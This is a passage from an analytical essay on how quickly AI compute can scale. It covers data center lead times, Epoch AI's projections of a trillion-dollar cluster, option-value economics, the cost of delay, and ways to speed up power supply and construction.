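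GPT-4.5 is a looser match, because OpenAI trained it across several clusters, so the start of the run didn't depend on when any one cluster opened. It raised the best score among models without the new reasoning methods by 1.8 points but didn't raise the best score overall.

Abilene is a weaker test. Its first building opened in September 2025. If OpenAI had used it as quickly as xAI used Colossus 1, a new model would have appeared around February 2026. OpenAI did release GPT-5.3 Codex that month, but it raised the best score by only 1.2 points. The next two record-setting models, in March and April, added 2.3 and 3.2 points. A very large campus can therefore open without a visible jump in scores. It's unclear how much Abilene contributed to these gains, because OpenAI may have trained some of these models elsewhere.

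Hardware could matter more again as the easy gains from post-training run out. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training compute would rise from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months, and any further increase would require a much larger total budget. In September 2025, Epoch AI therefore expected this growth rate to last little more than a year, and thought GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

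Companies had kept building data centers while the training runs for their best models grew slowly, so they had more compute available for each run. If a company learns to use the new methods on a much larger model, it could make its next training run several times larger on machines it already has. That could produce a larger jump than any since 2024, and the timing would depend on when the methods were ready, even if the data center had opened long before.

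## Do delays lengthen as projects grow, and can they be shortened?

Larger AI projects take longer because, as they grow, they require a new data center, then a new power plant, and eventually a new chip factory. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the wait, which would postpone the first trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. That five-year delay depends on a strong assumption about how delays slow growth, and milder assumptions give a delay of about two years. Companies can often save a year or more by finding power sooner, but they have no comparable way to shorten the wait for a chip factory.

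### Why bigger orders take longer

A company that needs only a few hundred chips can rent them within days. In Epoch AI's estimates, the wait for a larger number depends on what has to be made or built first.

| What has to happen | Value of the company's compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| The company rents chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| It buys chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
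| It builds a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| It builds a very large data center or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A chip maker expands an existing factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A chip maker builds a new leading-edge factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

A straight line through the middle of these ranges rises by about one year for each tenfold increase, which matches Epoch AI's estimate. Without the last row, the line rises by about nine months.

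The last row is also the hardest to apply to a single company. TSMC expands for all its customers, so a company that wants $300 billion of compute would wait four to five years only if no suitable factory were already under construction. But if several AI companies want the same factory's output, even a smaller order might have to wait for a new one.

xAI's two Memphis sites fit the estimate, since Colossus 2 took 9 to 11 months longer than Colossus 1 to reach about eight times the power. Two sites from one company are weak evidence, though.

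### Where the five-year slip comes from

Epoch AI's projection starts with OpenAI, which probably had just over $15 billion of compute in 2025. OpenAI's annual spending on compute had grown about 2.2x in a year, and the projection extends that rate to its total compute. The total reaches $1 trillion when

15 × 2.2^t = 1,000

This gives *t* = 5.3 years, or late 2030 if the count starts in mid-2025.

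A trillion dollars is 67 times $15 billion, or 1.82 tenfold increases. If each tenfold increase adds a year to the delay, the order that completes the trillion-dollar cluster takes 1.8 years longer to arrive than an order does today. As long as OpenAI keeps increasing its orders 2.2x a year, this longer delay has no other effect, and the cluster arrives in mid-2032.

A five-year slip requires growth itself to slow. In the earlier one-pass model, a company waits for each investment to pay off before it makes the next, so doubling the loop time halves the continuous growth rate. Suppose the lead time starts at *L* years and rises by *k* years with each tenfold increase. The time needed for *x* tenfold increases is then

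(x + kx²/(2L)) / 0.342

where 0.342 is the number of tenfold increases a company completes in a year at 2.2x growth. The table shows how many years later the trillion-dollar cluster arrives.

| Assumption | Slip if each tenfold increase adds 12 months | Slip if it adds 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| Orders keep growing 2.2x a year but arrive later | 1.8 years | 1.2 years |
| Growth slows as the lead time rises from 2.5 years | 1.9 years | 1.3 years |
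| Growth slows as the lead time rises from 1 year | 4.9 years | 3.2 years |

Epoch AI says the delays accumulate but gives no formula. The last row comes closest to its date of 2035, but that row starts from a delay of one year, while Epoch AI's own lead-time table gives two to three years for a company with $15 billion of compute. An extra year slows growth less when the delay is already long, so with a starting delay of 2.5 years, the date slips by less than two years.

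The table includes eight months because Epoch AI also uses that figure. Its main estimate is about a year, but later in the same article it suggests that lead times might rise by four months "instead of 8 months" for each tenfold increase. At eight months, even the last row puts the cluster in early 2034.

The projection covers all of a company's compute, not its largest training run. Epoch AI thought companies could keep increasing training compute 5x a year for another year or two by using a larger share of their machines for training.

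### Do investors wait for results?

The longer slip depends on Epoch AI's premise that investors scale up in stages, each perhaps a tenfold increase. Paying for a thousandfold increase at once would be far riskier. Hardware for the second phase of Colossus cost nearly $10 billion, and a thousand times that is nearly $10 trillion. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief.

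Economists call the benefit of being able to decide later *option value*. A company that postpones an irreversible investment can still cancel it if the news is bad. Majd and Pindyck (1985), in *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*, calculate how option value affects projects that take years to build. In their main example, a factory costs $6 million and the company can spend at most $1 million a year. It can pause construction and resume later at no extra cost. The value of a finished factory fluctuates by about 20% a year, and each year of delay costs the company 6% of that value.

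The construction costs, spread over six years, have a present value of $5.65 million. If the company only compared costs with expected returns, it would start building once a finished factory was worth about $8.1 million. This is more than the costs because the company must go six years without the factory's earnings. If it also accounts for the value of waiting, it should hold off until a finished factory is worth $11 million, or $24.5 million if values fluctuate by 40% a year.

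The required value falls as construction proceeds, because less of the cost remains. Halfway through, the company should continue as long as a finished factory is worth at least $5.2 million, less than half the value required to start. By the same reasoning, an AI company might hesitate to begin a campus but still finish one already under way after demand turned out lower than expected.

Competition weakens the case for waiting. In *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?*, Mason and Weeds (2003) study two companies that can each make the same irreversible investment, where the first to invest gains an advantage. The risk that a rival will move first can eliminate the benefit of waiting. More uncertainty can even lead the first company to invest sooner, for example because it makes the second company wait longer, which gives the first more time without a competitor.

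For AI companies, being first probably matters more in securing supplies than in releasing models. The median lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index lasted only about seven weeks, but a company that reserves turbines or memory chips first can leave its rivals waiting for years.

A long build lag can also make waiting less attractive. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, finds that uncertainty reduces investment when the lag is short. With a long enough lag, some extra uncertainty increases investment, and a longer lag widens the range over which this holds. A company that waits until demand is obvious can miss the best years while it is still building. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* derives an extreme case in which the lag exceeds a certain length and the company values future money as highly as present money. The company's best plan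 is then the same as it would be without uncertainty.

AI companies don't value future money that highly, since their investors expect a return. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* (1996) also supports caution, reporting that US manufacturers invested less when they faced more uncertainty. Epoch AI's premise is therefore reasonable for ordinary companies, but competition for scarce supplies gives AI companies an unusually strong reason to commit early.

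Investors could also commit earlier if researchers learned to predict how much productivity a given amount of compute will bring, which Epoch AI considers possible.

### The projection against 2025 and 2026

Spending grew quickly after Epoch AI published its projection. Anthropic's compute costs in the second quarter of 2026 were four times what they were a year earlier, well above the projected 2.2x. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies planned 77% more capital expenditure than in 2025. That growth is slower than 2.2x, but the figure covers much larger companies and includes some spending unrelated to AI.

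These figures can't yet settle the question, because a lengthening delay has little effect at first. In the calculation that gives a slip of 4.9 years, OpenAI has about $30 billion of compute in mid-2026, compared with $33 billion on the old trend. By mid-2027 it has $52 billion, compared with $73 billion, so data from 2027 and 2028 will be a much better test.

Evidence from individual sites is mixed. Epoch AI's latest projected date for Meta's Hyperion campus is about two years earlier than the one it cited in 2025, while Abilene ran about six months late.

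Anthropic has also committed money sooner than the staged-investment premise implies, since its roughly $900 billion of commitments far exceed its revenue. But it will pay that sum over many years, so the commitments are still far from a trillion-dollar cluster.

### What a year's delay costs

A one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt US data center about $543 million, or more than 5% of its lifetime value. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) reach this estimate in *The Compute Coalition*, using a financial model they developed at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Doubling the electricity price would cost the same site $441 million, and losing the usual state tax breaks would cost $338 million.

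The site would earn nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, or about $2.4 billion a year. A year's delay costs less than a quarter of that because most of the revenue arrives later instead of disappearing, and the owner usually buys the chips later too. The cost estimates are best treated as approximate because they don't rise smoothly with the length of the delay: a six-month delay costs $353 million and an 18-month delay costs $877 million.

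A cost of 5% a year is close to the 6% in Majd and Pindyck's example, where waiting still made sense. If delay is costly, a company has good reason to finish a project quickly once it has decided to build it, but not necessarily to decide sooner.

Newkirk and colleagues value time more highly. They count every hour that a chip waits for power as a loss of $2.40, the price of renting one of Nvidia's H100s, and include it in the cost of power:

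adjusted cost per kilowatt-hour = (construction + running costs + lost compute) / energy delivered

Future costs and energy are discounted at 7% a year. A site with 100,000 H100s loses about $2.1 billion of compute for each year of delay.

That loss outweighs large differences in energy prices. In West Texas, solar panels and batteries on a direct-current network supply power at 27 cents a kilowatt-hour. Panels, batteries and chips all use direct current, and avoiding conversions cuts energy costs by an average of 18%. If grid power cost 6 cents, using the grid would save the site about $170 million a year, not counting cooling. Those savings would take more than 12 years to make up for one year's wait.

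Solar is the cheapest option in 85% of US locations because of its shorter wait. The grid is cheapest in the rest, including East Texas and Georgia, where electricity prices are low and connections are relatively quick. If gas plants come online faster, solar is cheapest in 55% of locations, gas in 35% and the grid in 9%.

These results depend heavily on how much a lost chip-hour costs. In half of the locations, a chip-hour has to be worth at least $1.61 before solar is cheaper than the grid. The Carnegie model implies that a delayed hour costs less than a quarter of what it would have earned, which is under 60 cents for an hour worth $2.40. At that price, the grid would be cheaper than solar in most places. The comparison is rough because the two models use different chips and time periods, but it suggests that the 85% figure is too high for companies that can wait to buy their chips.

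Newkirk and colleagues also assume that developers can get land without delay and that all the direct-current safety equipment will be available, though some of it isn't yet on the market. Both assumptions favor solar.

### Ways to save time

The table shows what companies can save if the step they shorten is the one holding up the site.

| Method | Possible saving | What can still cause a delay |
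|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines or engines on site | A year or more | Deliveries of turbines |
| Solar panels and batteries on site | Up to three years, against a five-year grid connection | Land and permits |
| An existing building | Up to about eight months to the first chips | Power and cooling |
| Factory-made modules or tents | A year or more, if they work as well as Meta's tents | Power and chips |
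| Early permits and deposits | Months | Manufacturing and construction |
| A rival's spare capacity | The whole build lag, for one company | The world's total supply |
| A flexible grid connection | Up to several years where the grid is full only at peak times | Local lines and transformers |

**On-site power.** US developers need one to two years to get their own generators, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, and many plan to switch to the grid later because it's cheaper. Turbines of about 50 megawatts or more take two to three years or longer to arrive, and the manufacturer GE Vernova has sold out through 2028. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) puts the wait for new gas turbines at five to seven years. Smaller turbines arrive sooner, but a gigawatt campus needs many of them.

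A developer that relies on the grid still needs someone to build power plants. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, DC, raised its forecast of demand for 2028–29 by about 2 gigawatts, but its July 2026 auction attracted only about half a gigawatt of new supply for that year. Crosier and colleagues point out that a company that builds a new plant lowers the price it receives for power from its other plants, so it may stop building while demand is still growing. An AI company can get around this by paying for a plant itself, and the Carnegie estimates suggest it could afford to pay well above the usual price for power.

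**Buildings and modules.** Few old factories like the one that houses Colossus 1 have enough power for a large data center. A developer can save time by having power and cooling units made in a factory while contractors lay the foundations. There are few published figures for how much time this saves. The closest evidence comes from Meta's tents, which halved its construction time.

**Permits and deposits.** A company can apply for permits and reserve equipment before it has raised the money for the whole project. OpenAI's Abilene site received its first permit for gas turbines within two weeks of applying, and at New Carlisle the permits for construction and air quality went through at the same time. If investors later back out, the company loses its fees and deposits but avoids the much larger cost of the chips. Option value is therefore a reason to take these cheap early steps, even when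 it is also a reason not to commit to the full project.

Deposits can also help other applicants. Industry insiders say developers drop two-thirds of their requests for data center power when they have to pay, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. With fewer speculative requests, grid engineers would have fewer studies to complete.

**A rival's capacity.** Taking over a competitor's data center, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1, works only when the competitor has machines to spare.

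**Flexible connections.** Grid operators plan for the hours of highest demand, so a data center that can cut its use at those times may be able to connect before the operator adds new lines. The International Energy Agency estimates that the United States and the European Union could connect about 110 gigawatts of new data centers if those centers reduced their demand 1% of the time. Even a site that shut down completely for that 1% would lose 88 hours a year. Over 12 years, that is about 44 days, much less than the time gained by opening a year earlier. Batteries could cover some of those hours.

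Texas similarly lets power plants connect before all the grid upgrades are complete and limits their output when lines are full. Projects there connect in two to three years, compared with five to seven elsewhere in the country.

Governments control part of the delay. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical project takes 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States and 42 months in Germany. Developers in both countries buy chips and turbines from the same few suppliers, so most of that gap probably comes from differences in grids and regulation.

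None of these methods makes a new chip factory open sooner. If AI companies grow enough to need one, they'll face the four-to-five-year wait listed in Epoch AI's table, however quickly they can connect a data center. They can avoid that wait only if chip makers start building before the orders arrive.

### Could AI and robots speed up construction?

AI will probably help with design and paperwork sooner than with physical work. Epoch AI says AI-designed projects and robot builders could shorten lead times, but calls the idea very speculative. Engineers already use AI for some of the analysis. For example, Newkirk and colleagues wrote their modeling software with help from Anthropic's Claude, then checked it themselves.

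Faster paperwork could shorten the wait to connect power plants to the US grid. In 2024, a plant of more than 20 megawatts waited a median of 30 months for approval to connect, and another 35 months passed before plants began commercial operation. If AI halved the approval time by running studies and drafting documents faster, the total would fall from 65 months to 50. The saving could be smaller, because officials would still have to make decisions and faster software wouldn't settle disputes with local residents.

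Robots could save more time, but only where labor is the constraint. Installing solar panels and fitting out buildings take large crews, and developers may face a shortage of skilled data center engineers. More workers or robots wouldn't shorten the roughly three months a wafer spends in a chip factory, because its layers have to go on in order.

The table shows how these savings would change the earlier timetable for a one-gigawatt campus if AI cut the time for land, design and permits from six months to two and robots doubled the speed of work on site.

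| Change | Power already available | New gas plant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 months | 48 months |
| AI speeds up the paperwork | 30 months | 48 months |
| Robots speed up work on site | 20 months | 42 months |
| Both | 16 months | 42 months |

If the campus relies on a new gas plant, it still waits 36 months for the turbine. Automation could shorten that wait only by speeding up the factories that make turbines and their parts. Those factories would first need robots, which other factories would have to build, so the wait would shrink slowly at first. Once enough robots were working, each new factory could open sooner than the last, but steps that take a fixed minimum time would still limit how short the wait could get.
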